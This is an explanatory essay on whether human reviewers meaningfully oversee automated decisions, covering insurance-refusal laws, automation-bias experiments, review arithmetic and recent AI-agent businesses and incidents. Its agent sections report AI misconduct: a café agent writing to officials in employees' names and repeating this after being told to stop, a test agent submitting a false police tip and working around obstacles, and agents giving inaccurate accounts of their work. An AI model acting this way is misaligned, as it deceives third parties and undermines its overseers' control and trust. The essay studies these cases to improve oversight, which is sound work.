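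Other states passed laws in 2025 that set different requirements for human involvement. Nebraska's law forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a refusal, so a quick signature might be enough to comply. Maryland's resembles California's and requires the software to take account of the patient's own clinical information. Texas bars automated systems from making a refusal even in part. Arizona's law comes closest to addressing what went wrong at Cigna. It requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

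These rules specify who decides and, in most cases, what evidence they must consider, but none sets a minimum review time, for good reason. Five minutes would be too long for a duplicate blood test and far too short for a disputed cancer treatment. Regulators could instead require insurers to report the median review time and the share of software recommendations that doctors reject. Neither figure would prove that a review was good, but an insurer would have struggled to justify an average of 1.2 seconds.

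In January 2026 Medicare began its own trial of AI-assisted prior approval. Traditional Medicare had rarely required such approval. In 2023 it conducted about one review per hundred patients, while the private plans conducted nearly two per patient. The trial, called WISeR, operates in six states and covers selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Technology companies screen the requests, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse one. Doctors can resubmit refused requests, and Medicare adjusts the companies' pay for the quality of their work. But the companies also earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request, so the clinician's employer has a direct financial interest in the refusal.

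## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Rules that require a clinician to sign each refusal depend on the clinician noticing when the software is wrong. In the 1990s, psychologists began using simulated cockpits to test whether people notice such errors, and later researchers ran similar tests on bail, hiring and lending decisions. In most of these experiments, people caught some of the machine's errors, missed many others, and sometimes overruled it when it was right.

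### Errors missed and errors followed

In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

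*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the results for the 12 of the 100 events on which the aid failed. On six of these, the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed 41 per cent of the events, while students without an aid missed only 3 per cent. On the other six, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Researchers call it an omission error when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation.

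Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it. An airline could reasonably install the aid on that basis. But a regulator who counted on pilots to catch the aid's mistakes would be disappointed, because students with the aid were much worse at noticing the events it missed.

The students underestimated the machine, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. But those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes how people who share a task with a machine unconsciously pass some of the responsibility to it, as they do with co-workers.

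Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Since they already knew this, more written instructions would probably not have helped.

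### Does accountability make people check?

People may take more care when they have to answer for the result, which is one reason to want an accountable human. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with another simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Students held accountable only for other things, such as their speed, did not improve in the same way. This is good evidence for the principle behind the IBM page, but it also suggests that an employer can lose the benefit by holding reviewers accountable for speed instead of accuracy. Cigna's monthly scorecard, for instance, measured how quickly doctors cleared their cases.

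The evidence from professionals is weaker. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots in a simulator by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. That might mean that feeling accountable makes people careful, or only that careful people tend to feel accountable. Professional pilots may also feel so accountable already that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

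The effect of accountability also depends on who asks for the explanation. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people often work harder and decide better, but that guessing what a third party wants can make their decisions worse. A clerk whose manager dislikes overrides can satisfy the manager by agreeing with the software. The clerk is then accountable in Bovens's sense, but the forum, here the manager, rewards the wrong behaviour.

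### Risk scores and selective trust

From the late 2010s, researchers turned to software that scores people, such as the risk scores American courts use. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online participants to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw the software's risk score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the software's.

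In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report that participants were also more inclined to follow a high score for a black defendant and a low score for a white one. This is worse than following the software every time, because a human who accepts only the advice that fits a prejudice can produce discriminatory decisions from a fairly neutral tool.

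Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for the same pattern in government in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). In three experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, with 904, people followed the prediction more often when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, but whether it came from the algorithm or the expert again made no significant difference.

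The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result is encouraging, but the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. Officials may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered more carefully than they would at work.

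People can also trust software too little. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and its 68 per cent accuracy rate. Only a minority changed their minds. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for a reluctance to use a program's advice even when it is better than a person's. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) argues that whether people rely on a machine too much or too little depends partly on the type of task and the level of automation.

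De-Arteaga and colleagues also had unusually good evidence from real work at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They were not in an experiment, so they were not trying to please researchers. They also had independent information about the case, which Cigna's doctors mostly lacked.

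Human review looks less reassuring in Catalonia's prisons, where officials use RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that the officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. Only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend, and the program does not show officials this figure. Changing a risk level also requires a second person's approval, so agreeing with the program is less work.

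These two figures do not prove that the officials are rubber-stamping. The 3.2 per cent covers all prisoners, including those the program rates low-risk, and the program may be right about most of them. A "high risk" can mean a risk well above average but still below 50 per cent. But an official who doesn't know how often such warnings come true can hardly decide how much weight to give them.

### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

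Most early experiments used students or online volunteers, and software much simpler than today's. More recent work has tested professionals on tasks closer to their own jobs. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

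The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair AI, though their own prejudices still influenced what they decided. Making the software fairer therefore helped more than having a professional check it.

This is not very surprising, because discrimination is hard to see in one file at a time. Suppose a bank's software marks women down slightly. Each refusal may look defensible to the clerk who reviews it, since some men with similar finances are also refused. The bias shows up only when somebody compares thousands of decisions. The clerk never sees that comparison, so having more time to read each file carefully would not help.

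People seem to have some sense of when a machine is wrong. In the second of the 2025 experiments reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a program recommended steering left or right. Participants followed it on 75 per cent of the trials where it was right, and still followed it on 57 per cent of those where it was wrong.

### What review does to 10,000 decisions

Whether such a reviewer is useful depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 recommendations and 300 of them are wrong. A clerk reviews them all and reverses 40 per cent of the wrong ones and 1 per cent of the right ones.

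The clerk corrects 120 of the 300 errors (40 per cent) and signs off on the other 180. The clerk also turns 97 of the 9,700 good recommendations (1 per cent) into wrong decisions. That leaves 277 wrong decisions, so the 10,000 reviews the bank paid for have reduced the number of errors by 23.

The table shows that small changes in the assumptions can make the review harmful or much more useful. In the last row, the clerk reviews only the 1,000 recommendations that the bank identifies as most likely to be wrong, which contain 200 of the 300 errors.

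| Situation | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Good recommendations spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 300 | 120 | 97 | 277 |
| The clerk reverses 2 per cent of the right ones | 300 | 120 | 194 | 374 |
| The software makes only 100 errors | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |
| The clerk reviews only the 1,000 riskiest files | 300 | 80 | 8 | 228 |

In the original example, the clerk does more harm than good if he rejects more than about 1.2 per cent of the right recommendations. The limit is this low because there are 32 right recommendations for every wrong one. The participants in *Transparent systems, opaque results* rejected about 25 per cent of the right recommendations. At that rate, the clerk would correct about 130 errors and create about 2,400. Clerks who know that the software is usually right would presumably overrule it much less often, but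 would then probably miss more of its errors.

The third row shows why a better model can make the same reviewer less useful. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in a review of more than 100 experiments. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary of the review, people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but outperformed both when the people were better. Vaccaro's comparison is strict, because a combination that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than people working without it.

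Counting errors also treats them as equally bad, which they often are not. If the clerk's 120 corrections spare people a wrongful refusal, and the 97 new errors are loans that cost the bank a little money, the review may be well worth keeping. If the clerk instead reverses 97 good approvals because he distrusts applicants from certain districts, it would be better to have no review. The bank needs to know which people each type of error affects, which the total does not show.

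The rate at which the clerk overrules the software also doesn't show how well he catches its errors. He reverses 217 recommendations, or 2.2 per cent. A clerk who reversed 217 files at random would have the same rate, but would correct only about six or seven errors and wrongly reverse about 210 good recommendations.

### Who feels responsible

The 180 applicants who still received a wrong decision have one that a human signed. If the bank convinces a regulator that the clerk's review was meaningful, those applicants also lose the protections of Article 22, even though the clerk missed the mistakes in their cases. The clerk may have to answer for those mistakes, so it matters whether he felt that the decisions were his.

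In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten short videos in which the drone got into difficulty, for example in bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose one of six responses. For some participants, an AI greyed out the options it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. They could also reject every option. In the last video, all six responses led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

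People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than people with two or more. They also felt they had understood the situation less well and done less to cause the outcome. Having six options rather than two made no significant difference. The number of options also did not significantly change how responsible participants thought the AI's developer was, so people with one option felt less responsible without holding the developer more responsible.

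Accuracy improved only among people with a single option, who had little to do except accept the AI's correct answer. They could have rejected it, but fewer than 2 per cent of all decisions in the experiment were rejections, perhaps because doing nothing would not save the drone. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because the restriction that most improved safety also removed the choice that made people feel responsible.

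The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not whether they deserved blame. Someone who ignores an obvious danger may feel innocent. But the participants who had only one option were probably right to feel less responsible, and an employer who blamed a clerk in that position would be using him as a moral crumple zone.

Delegating to a machine may also make deliberate wrongdoing easier. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with only 12 to 16 per cent when they could instead tell a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy.

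Setting a goal of this kind let people benefit from a lie without telling one or explicitly asking for one. The studies also found that AI models were more willing than human agents to follow plainly dishonest instructions. A human assistant may refuse or look uncomfortable, which gives the person in charge a reason to hesitate.

These findings are about the people who set a machine's goals, who are usually senior to those who review its output. Cheating at dice for small sums is very different from running an insurance company, but an executive who tells a department to reduce costs and never asks how its software does this is in a similar position to the participants who chose profit. Making a junior employee sign each result would not address that executive's choice.

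### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green used the evidence on human review to argue against laws that rely on such review. He argued that people mostly can't do what these laws expect of them, and that the laws make bad software look acceptable. An agency that wants to buy a doubtful system can point to the official who will check its results, then blame that official if the system harms someone. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

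Green wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the decision is suitable for one at all, and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm properly. The public should then be able to examine this justification and approve or reject it. This would move the burden from the official who sees one file to the institution that chose the system, but Green does not conclude that software should decide alone.

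The argument explains some of what happened at Cigna, where a doctor's signature helped a bulk process look like the medical review the rules required. But it is hard to show that oversight rules generally cause institutions to adopt worse software, because nobody knows what they would have bought without those rules. Robodebt's online system went ahead without a reviewer in many cases, so an agency that wants the savings badly enough may not need human review to justify using such software.

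Others reply that reviewers fail because institutions design their job badly, and that they would do better in a well-designed one. The Allegheny hotline supports this reply, since its staff responded sensibly to wrong scores. But the reply does not refute Green unless the institution tests its own reviewers. A bank can't assume that its clerks will do as well as the hotline's staff just because both can overrule a computer.

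### Ways to improve review

#### Judging before seeing the advice

If people see the machine's answer first, it can influence how they read everything else. One remedy is to make them record their own judgement beforehand. In a second 2019 paper by Green and Chen, the most accurate group estimated a defendant's risk before seeing the software's estimate and could then revise their own. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people choosing ingredients for healthier meals were less likely to follow wrong advice if they had already made a choice. Participants tended to dislike the designs that did most to prevent over-reliance, which may discourage companies from using them.

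In their first experiment, Agudo and colleagues found that people were less likely to judge a case correctly if they saw an AI's wrong answer first. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three criminal cases and judge how likely the defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. In the third case, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged after seeing it.

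The people who had judged first then saw the AI's answer and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43 per cent of them gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34 per cent in the other group. Only 25 of the 150 participants simply adopted the AI's view. Many apparently settled on "medium" when the evidence clearly pointed to high or low. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same result. After seeing the AI's answers, about 30 per cent of each group correctly judged all three cases that the AI had got wrong.

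Reviewers therefore form better opinions when they judge first, but the benefit may be lost if the final step is to confirm or modify the machine's answer. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should decide and the AI then give a second opinion, with another person or a committee settling any disagreement. This would be expensive for 10,000 loans. A bank could use this procedure for the cases where the clerk and the software disagree, but it would still have to pay the clerk to judge every file first.

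#### Limiting the workload

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research indicating that people may rely more on a machine when they are under time pressure or the task is complex. There is less direct evidence on how many files a reviewer can handle. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's marking of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each.

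Many of the experts tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops recorded the experts' experiences rather than how many errors they caught, so they do not prove that selective checking is more accurate. The arithmetic in the last row of the table favours selective checking if the bank can tell which files are risky.

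With selective review, the 9,000 decisions that no clerk reviewed would be solely automated under the British regulator's draft guidance, so the bank would have to offer those applicants the safeguards in Article 22C. It seems reasonable to accept that duty in order to stop pretending to review those decisions.

#### Instructions, training and explanations

Simple measures have had mixed results. In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka gave 144 students the same kind of flight task, some working alone and others in pairs. Telling them to verify the aid's recommendations did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation. Having a second crew member did not help either. That student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and both students watched the same display, so the second student was not an independent reviewer. Still,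 the result suggests that Uber's rule requiring two employees to agree was not much of a safeguard in itself.

Training did help with one kind of error. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. But they missed just as many events as the other students when the aid gave no alert. This is a problem for Article 14's emphasis on making overseers aware of automation bias, because awareness seems to help people question wrong recommendations more than it helps them notice events the aid doesn't flag.

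Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch machine errors. In an experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managing uncrewed vehicles used a system's advice more accurately when they could see more of how it worked, but showing them how confident the system was made no difference. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found no significant benefit from transparency when the program was wrong. An explanation is useful if it helps the reviewer find something to check, which a confidence score does not do.

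#### Recording reasons for agreement

Many systems ask reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with the machine, which makes agreeing quicker. A bank could remove this advantage by requiring a reason for approval too. Skitka's results on accountability suggest that this could make clerks more careful if they expect somebody to read what they write and ask whether it was right. It is unlikely to help if they can choose "consistent with policy" from a menu.

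In the drone experiment, people had to explain their reasoning after each decision, and their answers showed that they had stayed engaged. But everyone had to do this, so the experiment could not show whether writing reasons improved their decisions. The reasons may also be false. In the 1998 study, some pilots remembered seeing confirmation on their instruments that had not been there. A clerk might just as sincerely write that the applicant's record showed unstable employment when he had seen only the score. It would be better to make him name the document he relied on, so that an auditor can open it.

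#### Auditing approvals

An audit can find mistakes that nobody complains about. In the original example, the clerk lets 9,783 recommendations stand, including the 180 errors he missed. If an expert properly re-examined a random 500 of these, about nine should be wrong, and from that the bank could estimate the total number of missed errors. The expert should decide each case before seeing the software's recommendation or the clerk's signature, since the experiments suggest that either could influence the result.

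Another way to test reviewers is to plant files whose right answer is already known. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. If a bank mixed 50 deliberately wrong refusals into a clerk's work and he caught 20, it would know he catches about 40 per cent of that kind of error. The bank would have to remove the planted files before anyone received a letter. It would also need to plant correct recommendations, because a clerk who reversed everything would catch all 50 errors.

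## AI agents that run shops, software and offices

The reviewers in most of these experiments judged one recommendation at a time, and nothing happened until they had decided. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as buying goods, writing to people or changing software. It may take hundreds of actions a day, and each one changes the situation for the next. The company using it can require human approval for all, some or none of these actions.

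### From one recommendation to hundreds of actions

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a shop's checkout page. The agent searches the code, edits three files, installs a tool, runs some tests and undoes one of its edits. It asks permission at each step, and the programmer keeps agreeing. The twenty-third request is to delete an old table from the customer database. It looks much like the other twenty-two, but nobody can undo the deletion, and the programmer can't judge the request without knowing whether any other part of the site still uses the table.

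Mitchell and colleagues point out that the programmer wants the agent to finish but is also supposed to stop it if it goes wrong, and that these two jobs conflict. The agent produces plans, notes and messages to other programs faster than she can read them, and its account of its own work may be inaccurate. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes automated tests.

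People who oversee agents may also lose their skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are less ready when it fails. A programmer who has not written checkout code for two years may no longer recognise a dangerous change to it.

Careless approval could make later agents harder to supervise. Developers often train models on human feedback, and they judge agents partly by how users respond to them. A tired user who approves a plan because it reads well sends the developer the same signal as a user who checked every step. If the developer trains on those signals, the next model may produce plans that sound more confident and are easier to skim, and tired users will approve those even faster. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and do not show it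 happening in any product. A developer could guard against it by auditing a sample of approvals before training on them.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This reply is strongest for actions that nobody can reverse. If the programmer can restore yesterday's code in a minute, she can learn from her mistakes without losing much.

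### How often people approve

Anthropic, which sells a programming agent called Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission. It also found that new users switched approval off in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent.

Like a clerk's overruling rate, the 93 per cent figure does not show how careful users were. A very careless user could produce the same figure. If two requests in a hundred are dangerous and he refuses seven at random, there is an 86 per cent chance that he will approve both dangerous ones.

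Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic's figures therefore fit a fairly reassuring explanation, in which people move from approving each action (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being on the loop). This may be a better use of their attention, but the agent has already acted by the time they object, so this kind of oversight suits work on a spare copy of the code better than work on a live customer database.

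### A shop in an office fridge

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, called Project Vend, began with a mini-fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent was a version of Anthropic's Claude model that staff nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and played the wholesaler.

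The first version lost money. According to Anthropic, the agent ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up almost all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

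The second version used newer models and better tools, and its weekly losses mostly stopped. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) credits much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent also could not pay directly, so a human had to check each purchase.

The company tried adding an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. This second agent refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so much of the generosity continued in other forms. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so one was a poor check on the other.

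People had to prevent some of the more serious mistakes. An employee proposed fixing a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

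The human check on purchases might not have stopped either mistake, because the agent was making promises in a chat and had not yet tried to pay for anything. The employees who intervened knew the relevant rules and happened to be reading the conversation, but most shops do not have customers who will supervise the manager.

Project Vend was also small enough to supervise closely. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 a machine. When the organisers let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test a machine, the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The people running the experiment bore the losses. They had chosen to take the risk, and they learned more from losing the stock than an ordinary owner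 would have.

### The store and the café

Andon Labs later opened businesses that served the public. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, called it Andon Market, and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. In Stockholm it gave another agent, Mona, about $21,000 to run a café. Luna runs on a Claude model and Mona runs on Google's Gemini.

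| Business | Choices left to the agent | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first version | Stock, prices, reordering, discounts | Restocked the fridge and acted as wholesaler |
| Office shop, second version | The same, plus finding and comparing suppliers | Checked each purchase and stopped some bad deals |
| Andon Market | Stock, suppliers, prices, opening hours, branding, hiring | Served customers, approved large purchases, reviewed a dismissal |
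| Stockholm café | Stock, suppliers, permits, hiring | Prepared the food and drink, and pointed out mistakes |

Hiring is a management decision, even on a narrow reading of the IBM page. When the café needed a barista, its agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made an offer. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says the arrangement has no human "decision-makers".

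This is somewhat exaggerated. Andon Labs' founders opened the San Francisco store's bank account, set its first priorities and continued to approve significant purchases, according to NBC News. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. If the agent had refused to pay a worker, the worker could have called someone at the company or sued it.

The two businesses have mostly lost money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the store's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 over five months. At that rate the remaining money would last about eight months, well short of the three-year lease, though opening costs probably made the early losses unusually large.

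*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 by mid-May 2026, about a month after opening. Its agent bought 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee suggested that the agent could work with only a limited amount of recent text and lost track of older orders once they no longer fitted.

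Trade at the café was still slow in November, with fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

These results are weak evidence that AI agents can't run shops. Many new cafés fail under human managers, and Andon Labs did not run a comparison café with a human in charge. Models have also improved quickly, and many of the mistakes look fixable. Requiring the agent to check a stock record before each purchase would probably have prevented the glove order. The experiments are more useful for showing who noticed mistakes and what they could do about them.

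The café's baristas told the agent that they could not cook the 120 eggs it had ordered because there was no stove. When it suggested a high-speed oven, they explained that the eggs would probably explode. They eventually put its strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them. The baristas were well informed but apparently had no power to block an order before it went out. Andon Labs had that power but was deliberately letting the agent make mistakes.

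### The agent that dismissed a worker

In August 2026 Andon Market dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the store's AI agent recommended the dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, though several headlines reported that an AI had fired a human. The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took the matter no further until Andon Labs asked it to search its records for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit.

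Andon Labs has said people intervene only if the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. But keeping a worker who is often late is neither illegal nor unethical, so the lab went beyond its own rule. It also influenced the agent's answer by choosing what to ask and when. The humans at Andon Labs therefore seem at least as responsible for the dismissal as the agent.

Of the five conditions of real review, two were clearly met: authority, because the reviewers could have refused, and time, because the lateness had gone on for months. The reviewers also had the attendance record and the agent's messages, although the published accounts do not show whether anyone asked the worker for an explanation. Independence was weaker, because the reviewers were judging the reply to their own question. The review still compares well with that of Uber's team in Kraków, and a review like this would probably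 make it easy for an employer to meet California's new requirement to corroborate a dismissal.

The agent, Luna, has presented itself as accountable for the store. In *On Running a Real Business*, it described making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and added, "If this store fails, it's my failure." In an interview with Sherwood News, it accepted the title of "de facto CEO".

These statements have little to do with accountability. An agent can apologize gracefully, but Andon Labs bears the $38,800 loss, and the agent will not have to find another job if the store closes. The workers had guaranteed pay, but some called having an AI boss "nauseating". To complain to someone who can change that, they have to go to the lab.

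### Costs for outsiders

Anyone who takes a job at Andon Market knows about the experiment, but the café's suppliers and the Swedish authorities did not agree to take part. The café's agent applied to the police for permission to put seats outside and attached a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police returned the application for revision. When the agent made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison (2026), who quotes Andon Labs' description of these events, considers it unethical to take up people's time in this way. He wants a human to approve any outgoing action that affects other people.

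Some of the agent's emails were also misleading. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, apparently because officials would answer a human faster. Staff told it to stop, but it did it again using another employee's name.

An official who received such an email could not have known whom to question. The employee named on it had not written it but might have had to explain it anyway. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" normally applies to an operator who has at least a little control over the machine, but this employee could have been blamed without being involved at all.

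Willison's rule would have prevented most of this with little extra work for people, because the café wrote to officials far less often than it made small decisions about supplies such as napkins. The rule is harder to apply to orders, since almost every order affects a supplier. A reasonable compromise would let the agent place routine orders by itself and require human approval for applications, complaints and anything it sends in a person's name.

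### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects tips from the public. The agent filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

No one at the police department noticed the tip. The site's records listed it as spam, and it never reached an investigator. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police searched the records and found the tip only after that. They called the delay unacceptable.

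Anthropic published a report on this and other incidents two days later. Most of them involved what it called "persistence", meaning the agent worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. In another case, an agent submitted forms to a government website that Anthropic did not name. The company called the overall impact minimal, suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and began changing how it trains its models. It also notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its own models in September.

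The company that ran the test found the mistake, explained it and changed its practices. That is more than Cigna did for its patients, and it supports Masley's view that people can correct a machine once they know what went wrong. But the correction began only after somebody at Anthropic noticed the mistake. The police could not have started it, because they did not know that an AI had written the tip. If the agent had identified itself and its operator on every form, the police could have called the operator in July.

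Anthropic answered as an organisation, which Bovens would allow. The police could criticise it in public, though it is less clear whether they could do much else. The decision that most needs defending is the one people made before the test began, to let a model invent tasks and carry them out on other people's live websites. Someone at the company could have required the model to stop before submitting anything, or built copies of the pages for it to practise on.

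### Who has to answer in law

In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known case on a company's liability for what its AI tells customers. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after the journey.

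Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. Moffatt won about C$812, including interest and fees.

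The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. But its reasoning applies even more naturally to an agent that signs a contract or places an order, because the company has given the agent the means to do so. The British data protection regulator similarly holds that an organisation using an agent remains responsible for complying with data protection law, however autonomously the agent acts. The regulator has also called for evidence on agents, which suggests that it is still working out what compliance requires in practice.

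Individual managers may also be held responsible. The American law firm Mintz (2026) warns employers that when a manager acts on an AI's recommendation, courts and juries will regard that manager as the decision-maker. This gives managers a good reason to read each recommendation before acting on it, and it creates a risk for those who have too many to read carefully.

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would make AI companies liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described it in December 2026 as a discussion draft. The argument for it is that the developer trained the model and is often the only party able to change it, since a café owner, for example, can't retrain Gemini. The argument against it is that the café's owner chose to let the agent email officials without supervision, and may supervise it even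 less if Google has to pay for the results.

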